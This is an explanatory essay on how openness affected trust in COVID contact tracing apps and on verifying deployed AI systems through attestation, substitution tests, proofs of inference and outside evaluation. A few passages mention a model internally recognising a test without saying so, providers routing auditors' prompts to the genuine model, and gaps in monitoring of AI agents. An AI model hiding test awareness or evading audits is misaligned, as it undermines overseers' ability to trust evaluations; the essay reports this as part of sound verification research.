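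This design would measure the effect of telling people about open code, which may be smaller than the effect of publishing it. Most people never read code, but they may hear on the news that independent programmers have read it and found nothing alarming, as happened in Germany. That news would reach people whatever their invitation said. To measure its effect, governments would have to publish code in different places at different times, in random order. American states had separate apps and could have done this, but with only a few dozen states the estimate would have been imprecise.

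## How misuse and visible failure changed trust

The experiments on persuading people to install an app measured how participants reacted to one they had only just read about. After a launch, people also see how the authorities behave and may change their minds. Singapore is the best-documented case because researchers were surveying TraceTogether users when a public assurance about the app turned out to be false.

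### Police access to TraceTogether data

On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, presented a wearable token that did the same job as the app. He told reporters that the data were "only used for contact tracing" and that only a small team of tracers would see them (Lay, 2020, *Wearable TraceTogether tokens have no internet connectivity, to be distributed mid-June 2020*). Vulcan Post (2021), a Singapore news site, quotes a firmer version, "purely for contact tracing. Period." The government had also published the app's protocol, BlueTrace, and open code called OpenTrace for other countries to use, according to *Contact Tracing Apps*.

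On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed them to obtain any data, including this (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day ministers disclosed that the police had already used the data in one investigation, a murder case. A fellow at RSIS, a Singapore research school, said citizens felt "baited and switched", according to the school's press summary *Coronavirus* (2021).

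"Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," the minister told parliament, referring to the Criminal Procedure Code (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). The government had opened the app's code to public scrutiny, as he reminded members in the same speech, but this did not help. Someone reading the code could check that a phone encrypted its records of encounters, deleted them after 25 days and did not record locations. The police could get around these protections because section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code let them order a person to hand over a phone or token, and the government could decrypt what was on it. This power was in a published law, but finding the problem required someone to compare the minister's assurance with criminal procedure, which is a lawyer's job rather than a programmer's.

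MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) dates the murder case to May 2020. If the data came from the days around the killing, the police probably obtained it by late June, because the phones would have deleted it after that. The police may therefore have obtained the data at about the time of the assurance, although the minister's account implies that he did not know.

The government admitted its error on 8 January in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and introduced a bill on 1 February, which parliament passed that month. The law allowed the police to use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and it overrode any other law. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both (MDDI's *Amendments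 In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). The law gave the police narrower access than they had under the Criminal Procedure Code, but wider access than the minister had promised in June. Australia had been stricter, with a federal law that barred any use of its app's data beyond contact tracing (Tarabay, *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data*, 2021).

By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted all the contact tracing data except those from the murder case. The police will keep these indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

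### What changed in Singapore

In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined the programme (Mothership, 2021). Balakrishnan inferred that Singaporeans trusted both the system and the police. By 30 April, 1,155 users had asked to leave and 4.92 million were registered (Balakrishnan, 2021, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*), or about one request for every 4,300 registered users.

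These numbers are poor evidence of trust. The government had announced in October 2020 that people would need TraceTogether to enter public venues, so anyone who left would soon have had to rejoin. People could also stop using TraceTogether, or use it less, and still be counted in the registration figures. A Singapore lawyer told Tarabay that many people had written in to say they might switch the device on only when they went out.

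Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,097 patients and visitors at a public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 for *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*. They scored people's stated concerns using a list that gives each word a value between −1 and 1. The average score was lowest in January 2021, when the news about the police came out. Yet by mid-February, 94% of respondents over 50 and 86% of younger ones were using TraceTogether.

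In January and February, 16% of the phrases people used about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. The share describing the data as secure rose to 13%, from 6% the previous summer. The disclosure may have alarmed some people while the government's explanations reassured others, but Huang and colleagues interviewed different people each time, so they could not tell whether individuals changed their minds. The scores had already begun to fall after the announcement about compulsory check-in.

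*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did follow the same people, but its first survey began in January 2021, so it has no baseline from before the disclosure. It analysed answers from 626 users who took part both then and in August. Those who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns six months later. But privacy concerns were only weakly linked to willingness to keep using TraceTogether voluntarily (standardised coefficient −0.07), while the benefits people saw in the app were linked to it much more strongly (0.53).

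In later interviews, a 24-year-old woman told the researchers she felt betrayed by the government over police access. A 56-year-old man was indifferent because he had nothing to hide. The disclosure clearly lost the government some goodwill, but because check-in was compulsory, it is impossible to tell how many people would have abandoned a voluntary app.

### The Luca app in Germany

German police misused data from Luca, a private app that recorded guests at restaurants and other venues. Luca was separate from the government's Corona-Warn-App. It stored each guest's name, address, phone number and length of stay in encrypted records that the venue could not read. If a guest turned out to be infected, the venue could release the records to the local health office, which could decrypt them, as Science Media Center's *Luca-App* explains.

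On 29 November 2021 a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and he later died. At the request of police looking for witnesses, the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to obtain guests' data from the Luca app (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). The police illegally used the data to trace 21 possible witnesses. Prosecutors apologised to the witnesses, according to IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022). The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings on 11 January 2022 (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*).

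In Singapore the police had a legal power to obtain the data, which a minister had overlooked. In Mainz they had no such power, but the health office could decrypt the data and cooperated. In both places, people entitled to decrypt the data passed them on, without anyone breaking the encryption. Nobody could abuse the Apple-Google framework in this way, mainly because no authority holds a key that turns the identifiers on a phone into names. 9to5Mac (2022) attributed this protection to the framework not tracking locations, but that is only part of the reason, since TraceTogether did not record locations either.

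The same state commissioner had warned that if the police used guest lists to investigate petty crime, many people would stop giving correct details, according to a statement on Virtuelles Datenschutzbüro. This may already have happened with paper lists. An expert interviewed by Krämer, Brachem and colleagues for *Smartphone Apps for Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic in Germany* said that many restaurant guests had entered false names because police in Bavaria had used such lists. Politicians warned that the Mainz case would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions (DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app*, 2022). But no published figures appear to show whether people used Luca less after the case, so its effect on trust is a matter of opinion.

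### A voluntary app beside mass surveillance in Israel

Israel's government ran two systems at once from March 2020. Its health ministry offered a voluntary app, HaMagen, which protected users' privacy. Its security service tracked the whole population's phones through the mobile network, without consent, to find people who had been near an infected person.

For *How Mass Surveillance Can Crowd Out Installations of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, Toch and Ayalon (2021) surveyed 519 Israelis in early May 2020, about six weeks after both systems had started. Participants read a short newspaper extract about each system, in random order, and answered questions about it. The app was installed on the phones of 166 participants, and another 45 had removed it.

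Toch and Ayalon found that, among people with similar opinions of the app, those who approved more of the surveillance were less likely to have the app. For each additional point of approval, the odds of having it were 45% lower, and the odds that someone who had installed it had since removed it were 8.6 times as high. With only 45 such people, though, the true figure for removal could be anywhere from 2.8 to 26. Trust in leaders had no clear link with installation.

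Toch and Ayalon call this "crowding out", meaning that a compulsory system weakens people's motivation to take part in a voluntary one. They suggest that surveillance may signal that the government does not trust its citizens, or may make people feel that their own choices are futile. They also suggest that it spares people the trouble of running an app and of deciding whether to report a contact. The last two reasons fit the result better, because people who felt distrusted or powerless would presumably not approve of the surveillance.

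The survey shows a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who removed the app because it drained the battery might then have come to value a system that required no effort. Toch and Ayalon call the situation a natural experiment, but every participant lived under the surveillance, so there was no comparison group. Opinions of the two systems were also closely correlated, and the negative link appears after adjusting for people's opinion of the app, so it does not show that supporters of surveillance as a whole were less likely to install the app.

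If surveillance did displace the app, it may have harmed contact tracing. Israel's state comptroller found that between 3.5% and 4.7% of people quarantined because of phone tracking had caught the virus, compared with 24% of those quarantined by human tracers.

### Who kept the app and who stopped

*Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology* (Horvath, Banducci and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,500 adults in England through surveys in July 2020, November 2020 and March 2021. In November, 41% said they were using the NHS COVID-19 app. By March, 124 of these users (12%) had stopped, while 98 of the non-users (7%) had started. Overall use fell by only about one percentage point, although more than 200 people had started or stopped using the app.

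People stopped using the app for different reasons from those that had kept others from installing it. In November, people were less likely to use it if they worried about privacy or if their friends, family or colleagues did not favour it. Those who had stopped by March were more likely to have doubted that the app was useful and to have worried about a lack of transparent evidence that it worked. Such evidence could hardly have existed in November, two months after the launch. Trust in government did not predict who used the app at first, but it did predict who started later.

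Evidence from Israel and Germany is similar. *The German Corona-App* (Riedel, 2020) reproduces a March 2020 survey of 1,041 people, conducted before Germany had an app. The most common reasons for not wanting one were fears of more surveillance after the pandemic (32%) and of phones becoming easier to hack (25%). Only 3.5% expected no benefit. Later, the Passau students who had used the Corona-Warn-App complained mostly about Bluetooth and the lack of any visible benefit.

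| | Associated with not installing | Associated with stopping |
|---|---|---|
| England | Privacy concerns; friends, family or colleagues not in favour | Doubts about usefulness; lack of evidence that the app worked |
| Israel | Privacy concerns; low opinion of the app; approval of surveillance | Battery use; low opinion of the app; approval of surveillance |
| Germany | Fear of surveillance and hacking | Having to keep Bluetooth on; little visible benefit |

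In Israel, privacy concerns had no clear link with removing the app. Privacy could still have mattered to users, because the people who worried most about it had often never installed an app and so had none to remove.

Simko, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy*, noticed a similar effect in their repeated surveys. From April to November 2020, they surveyed about 100 people at a time in several countries, including the United States, and focused on those without an app. Views on privacy stayed roughly stable. But as less worried people installed apps and left this group, those who remained could appear more worried even if nobody had changed their mind. With samples this small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the surveys could have missed moderate changes.

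The English results also have limits, because people reported their own use and England was in lockdown in March 2021, when they had few venues to check into and fewer contacts to record. Some may have stopped using the app because it was of little use at the time, whatever they thought of it. Canada's experience does not resolve this uncertainty, because no survey appears to have established why people stopped using COVID Alert.

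Users' reactions to technical failures are even harder to measure. The November survey in England took place soon after the health department disclosed that the app's risk threshold had been wrong, but there was no earlier measure of use to compare it with. No comparable panel appears to have followed COCOA's users in Japan through the failure on Android phones.

### Did openness persuade the public or the specialists?

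Riedel calls the Corona-Warn-App a success story and argues that involving civil society through open code "encourages trust in the finished product". Between November 2020 and April 2021, Krämer and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, mostly academics who had published or spoken on contact tracing apps. The experts largely agreed, and one called transparency a "basis of trust". But another thought that understanding the app required far more knowledge than an ordinary consumer has, and a third said many people did not know where to find the information. The interviews are good evidence of what specialists believed, but they did not measure the public's trust.

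Openness may have worked less directly, by letting specialists such as the Chaos Computer Club examine the code. Most people may then have heard that the specialists had found nothing alarming, and trusted their verdict.

Surveys elsewhere suggest that published information often failed to reach the public. In Singapore, three quarters of the responses about data security between July and October 2020 mentioned location tracking, although the published code showed that the app did not track location. In England, about 40% of users wrongly believed that the NHS app collected their exact location, and about three quarters of the people who thought the police had access to the app's data did not use it. These mistakes are evidence that openness does not inform people directly, but they do not show that specialists' approval persuaded anyone, since many of these people had evidently not heard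 that specialists approved of the decentralised design either.

Involving specialists is also different from involving the public. Researchers at ETH Zurich, whose work Swissinfo reported, complained that governments had often released apps without involving the public at any stage. They recommended giving civil society groups seats on the bodies that oversee the apps.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If openness itself builds trust, people who learn that an app's code is public should trust it more even before anyone has reviewed it. If trust depends on specialists' approval, it should rise after a favourable review and fall after an unfavourable one, even though the code is still public. Approval from the same specialists should also raise trust in a closed app, provided they could examine it privately.

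Germany's experience cannot separate these explanations, because only about seven weeks passed between the government's change of design and the app's launch. A better test would survey the same people three times: before the code's release, between the release and the reviewers' verdict, and after the verdict. Researchers would ask what each person had heard and check who had installed the app and kept it. People who follow the news may differ from others, so researchers should also tell a randomly chosen group about the verdict.

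Singapore came close to an especially informative case, in which specialists withdraw their support from a voluntary app whose code stays open. Harish Pillay, a software engineer who had volunteered to help with TraceTogether, told Tarabay after the disclosure that "the trust factor that was there was reduced". Pillay belonged to an opposition party but had put politics aside to support the app. Registrations kept rising, but people needed TraceTogether for daily life, so the rise does not show whether they shared his disappointment.

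## What outsiders can inspect in a deployed AI system

Outside specialists could check contact tracing apps largely because programmers had written down, line by line, what the apps should do. Developers write only part of an AI system this way. The rest comes from training, in which a computer adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit past examples. Outsiders can therefore learn less from an AI system's published code than they could from an app's.

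Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of becoming critically ill within a day, and nurses receive an alert about anyone whose risk is high. A company trained the model and runs it on its own servers. Someone who wanted to check this invented system would have to examine five layers:

- Training data. These are past patients' records, with a note of who became critically ill. An outsider who had them could find out which groups of patients were missing and how the developers had defined the outcome. If they counted only transfers to intensive care, for example, the model would have learned to treat patients who died on an ordinary ward as low-risk.
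- Weights. Anyone who has the weights and the means to run them can try the model on other patients, compare its estimates with what happened, or change one detail of a record and watch the estimate move. This does not show whether the company is running the same weights for the hospital.
- Surrounding code. This part fetches test results, converts units and fills in missing values. Outsiders can read it like any app's code. They might notice that it replaces a missing blood test with a normal result, which makes an untested patient look healthy.
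- Instructions and thresholds. The threshold determines which estimates trigger an alert. If a language model also summarises the doctors' notes, written instructions tell it what to look for. These settings are short and easy to change. A dated public record of them would let outsiders work out who should have triggered an alert on any given day.
- The service. This means the servers and the people who can alter them. The company can publish a list of versions and dates, but a list cannot prove what is running now.

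### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights if anyone can download its learned parameters, whether or not its training data and code are public. For example, the 400 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick are available under Meta's own licence (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Open source normally means that people can read and change what the programmers wrote. Weights are closer to a compiled program, because people can run and modify them but cannot recover the data and decisions that produced them.

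Some weights are readable. Many hospital risk scores are simple formulas, such as this invented one:

- risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = −9 + 0.05 × age + 0.04 × heart rate

A doctor using a simple risk score can see how much each factor, such as age or a fast pulse, adds to the risk. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, many layers of calculation mix the inputs together, so a single weight means little on its own. GitHub could point to the lines of code that made the server for Germany's app vulnerable, but a neural network's behaviour can't be traced to particular lines in this way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work.

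Teague and others decompiled COVIDSafe, and researchers who study the inside of AI models once hoped to do something similar with model weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper that compared the work to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full explanation of this kind. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), this proved difficult, and the team has moved to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025 (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

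One newer method translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Outsiders can use these tools only on models whose weights they have.

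Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they respond. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error measure by only 2.9%. All of these researchers work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs. Even if they do, a hospital would still need to test the model on patients to learn how often it misses the sickest ones, because a description of every neuron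 would not show this.

### A changed threshold

The system can pick out different people even when its code and weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital's model has scored 1,000 patients, 70 of whom later became critically ill.

| Risk estimate | Patients | Later critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 20 | 10 |
| 30–39% | 30 | 10 |
| 20–29% | 50 | 12 |
| 10–19% | 150 | 20 |
| Below 10% | 750 | 18 |

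When the alert threshold is an estimated risk of 20%, nurses receive alerts about 100 patients, including 32 of the 70 who become critically ill. If someone raises the threshold to 30% on Tuesday because the ward is short of staff, nurses receive 50 alerts, including only 20 of the 70. A patient with an estimated risk of 24% triggers an alert on Monday but not on Tuesday, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. An outsider who compared fingerprints of the code and weights from the two days would find them identical.

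Developers can also change the score but forget to update the threshold, as happened in England and Wales. If an update halved every estimate and the hospital kept its 20% threshold, only the 20 patients who used to score at least 40% would trigger an alert, and nurses would learn of 10 of the 70. To catch this, an outsider would need the new weights, the current threshold and some idea of how many alerts to expect.

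### Remote attestation

Morio and colleagues could read the French server's code but could not be sure that the server ran it. Remote attestation addresses this problem with a signed statement from hardware that tells a distant user which software a server is running. In outline, it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, a protected chip computes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the software it loads.
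2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved versions. Nobody can remove an entry from this log without others noticing.
4. If the hash is there, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

The public log matters as much as the signature, because users' devices accept only versions recorded in it. Without the log, an operator could show researchers one version and give a particular user another.

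Apple introduced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. It ran on Apple's own chips in the company's own data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of its assistant Siri that uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and runs on Nvidia processors (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*).

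*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple plans to keep the same guarantees in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two chips from independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer should not be able to defeat it alone. Apple also promised to publish all the compiled programs and give researchers access to live servers. But it planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users had fewer of them.

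Outsiders can examine Apple's Private Cloud Compute far more closely than they could any contact tracing server. SecurityWeek reported that, for the original version, Apple published the source code of some components, including the one that checks attestations, and offered rewards of between $50,000 and $1 million for finding serious faults. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) presented an academic analysis, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, at a security conference in June. Apple (2026) also published a report involving the accountancy firm Ernst & Young on its controls over server setup. Apple commissioned that report, so it is not an independent review.

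The hash covers only what the designers include in it. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a comparable service for Meta's WhatsApp in August 2025 and rated eight faults as high-severity. According to flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, each fault let a server pass attestation even though the measurement was incomplete. Meta may have fixed them since. The hospital's system could have the same weakness if the program read its threshold from a database after starting, because someone could then change the threshold without changing the hash.

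Another complaint in the blog is that Apple offers no reproducible build. This is a fair criticism, but it is less serious because Apple publishes the compiled programs. Researchers can analyse the code that runs, as they did with COVIDSafe, although this takes longer than reading source code.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Most AI services offer no attestation. Users pay for a named model and receive only text, so a provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Auditors have therefore developed tests to detect signs of substitution in the replies.

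*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test. The auditor generates many replies to a prompt with an authentic copy of the model and ranks the service's reply among them by a numerical score. If the service is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies cluster at one end over many prompts, the service is probably running something else. The auditor needs an authentic copy, so open weights make the test much easier. The paper reports results for models that had been replaced, retrained or quantised. A quantised model stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers.

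Honest providers may also add their own default instructions or choose a different temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these differences. An unusual setting makes all replies slightly more unlikely for the claimed model, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that remain unlikely at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

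Those rates are useful for choosing which providers to investigate, but too weak to prove that any one of them cheated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers cheat in this way. A test that flags 69% of cheaters and 6.9% of honest providers would flag about 35 cheaters and 66 honest providers, so about two-thirds of the flagged providers would be honest.

The number of requests an audit needs depends on how often a substitute gives itself away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this formula:

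- requests needed = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the chance that one of the substitute's replies is recognisable. If the substitute answers 10% of requests and 30% of its replies are recognisable, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing it needs about 100 requests. If only 3% are recognisable, the auditor needs about 1,000. In the study, q depended heavily on the model and the test prompts when the substitute was a copy of the same model with less precise weights.

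A provider can also recognise an auditor's prompts and send those requests to the genuine model. The hospital could check its model more easily if the model always gave the same estimate for the same record. With a trusted copy, the hospital could run a random sample of real patient records through both models and compare the estimates. Any difference would need explaining, though it might come from the surrounding code rather than the weights.

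### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference is mathematical evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the user's input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that such a proof would expose a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who alters the reply in transit. The user has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof but, unlike with attestation, does not have to trust a chip's manufacturer.

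The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one earlier system took almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and that another proved between 86 and 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. FlashProve, which Anthropic and its academic partners released in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second, or 6,600 a minute, for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick on one high-end processor.

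According to Pogorelec, FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much processor time as producing the answer normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. *Sable* (2026), another new system, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. It can also cover the random choice of words, which adds almost no time.

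A much faster method gives a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals a small selection for checking. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older cryptographic system, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The new method assumes that a different model's intermediate values could be told apart from the real ones. The researchers tested this assumption, but no mathematical proof rules out a determined cheat finding a way round it.

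Customers could also reduce the cost by having the provider commit to every answer, then choosing only some for it to prove. If a substitute model had produced 10% of the answers, 29 random checks would have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of missing it. At FlashProve's usual overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing bill. This works only if the provider cannot predict which answers will be checked and keeps the data it needs to prove them later.

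FlashProve has a version of the problem that reproducible builds address. Its designers proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, that the protocol is sound. But Anthropic does not promise that the research paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. The two programs for checking proofs agreed on every test, but someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express what users care about.

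A proof covers only the specified computation. For the hospital, a proof about the weights alone would show that the agreed model produced an estimate of 24%, but not that the code had fetched the right patient's blood test or that the threshold was still 20%. The company could include both in the statement to be proved, but only if someone thought to do so.

None of these methods shows that a system works well. In autumn 2020, attestation would have confirmed that Android phones in Japan were running the official version of COCOA, even though that version could not warn anyone. Identity checks can, however, show whether the system in use is the one that was tested. If researchers find that a model misses few sick patients, the result helps a hospital only if the hospital runs the same model with the same settings.

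### The case against publishing everything

Some developers object to publishing weights because people could misuse them. A general-purpose model that can find security flaws could help an attacker, and anyone who downloads it can try to train away its safeguards. Germany's developers could repair their server in six days, but a developer cannot recall copies of a dangerous model. This is a strong reason to withhold the weights of the most capable models. It hardly applies to a model that only ranks patients by risk, and it does not justify hiding how a service uses a model. A company can keep the weights private and still publish the instructions it gives the model, its thresholds and a log of versions.

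Protecting personal data is a better reason for secrecy in a hospital. Removing names from medical records is often not enough to hide patients' identities, because a rare diagnosis, an age and an admission date may together identify someone. Models can also memorise parts of their training data, so publishing a model's weights may disclose some of it. The company could instead publish how it chose the patients, how it defined the outcome and how often the model errs for each group. Approved researchers could examine the records at a secure site. Developers can also use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that systems already exist for proving that a developer trained a model with differential privacy.

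Companies also argue that publication would let competitors copy in minutes a model that may have taken years of data collection and training. Proofs of inference partly address this, because they can identify a model without revealing its weights. A hospital can also require a trusted copy for testing under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to rely on whoever does the testing, as Norwegians had to rely on the experts who read the first Smittestopp's closed code. But trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold settings that took little work to produce, such as the alert threshold. The hospital can choose that threshold itself, and publishing it would give a competitor almost nothing.

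## Outside testing of AI, the duty to respond, and public trust

A hospital can use remote attestation to check which model a server is running, but someone still has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients. Researchers did this for a widely used American model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They did not need the model's code, because their hospital had the model's scores and the patients' records. But they had no power to make anyone act on the results.

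### The sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked these scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of them. With the alert threshold at a score of 6:

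- The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%.
- Only 843 of those stays (12%) involved sepsis.
- The model missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis (67%).
- It picked out only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

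Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Predictions could therefore count as correct even if they only flagged what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but thought that definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

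Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

### What changed after 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version ran unseen in the background, so the study could compare both on the same patients. The second row of the table assumes that each hospital sets its threshold to catch 60% of cases.

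| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's own tests of version 2 had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures roughly matched those from outside tests. Version 2 was clearly better, but most of its alerts were still false.

To catch 60% of cases, the same product needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The 60% excludes people who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count result was available, because version 2 cannot score patients reliably in that hour without one. These people made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model would have flagged about 42% of all sepsis patients there in advance (0.6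 × 0.7).

Doctors could see version 2's alerts during this study, which may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify suspected infections. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a silent test. For over five months in 2024, the hospital group Mass General Brigham stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, and only afterwards considered using the model. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign that they suspect sepsis.

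Outside testing probably contributed to the improvement, since version 2 addressed several of the critics' objections, but Epic might have revised its model anyway. Hospitals were slow to switch. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Some of these may have found that version 1 worked well for their own patients, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without checking this. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

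### Who may examine a model, and with what access

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests leading AI systems before and after their release. It had studied more than 30 by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. But it is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it cannot halt a product as Norway's data protection authority halted the first Smittestopp app.

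Private organisations also test AI companies' systems by agreement. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, after researchers with deep access had examined it. OpenAI extended the monitoring.

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can demand:

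- It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach.
- It can require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This should make it harder for a company to recognise their requests and treat them differently.
- It can appoint outside experts, taking into account any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months.
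- If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, it can keep the model off the market while it investigates.

Norway's expert group could read the code of the country's first contact tracing app, Smittestopp, but could not inspect the live system. The European Commission's evaluators can demand both kinds of access from AI developers, and developers that refuse face fines. The EU has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

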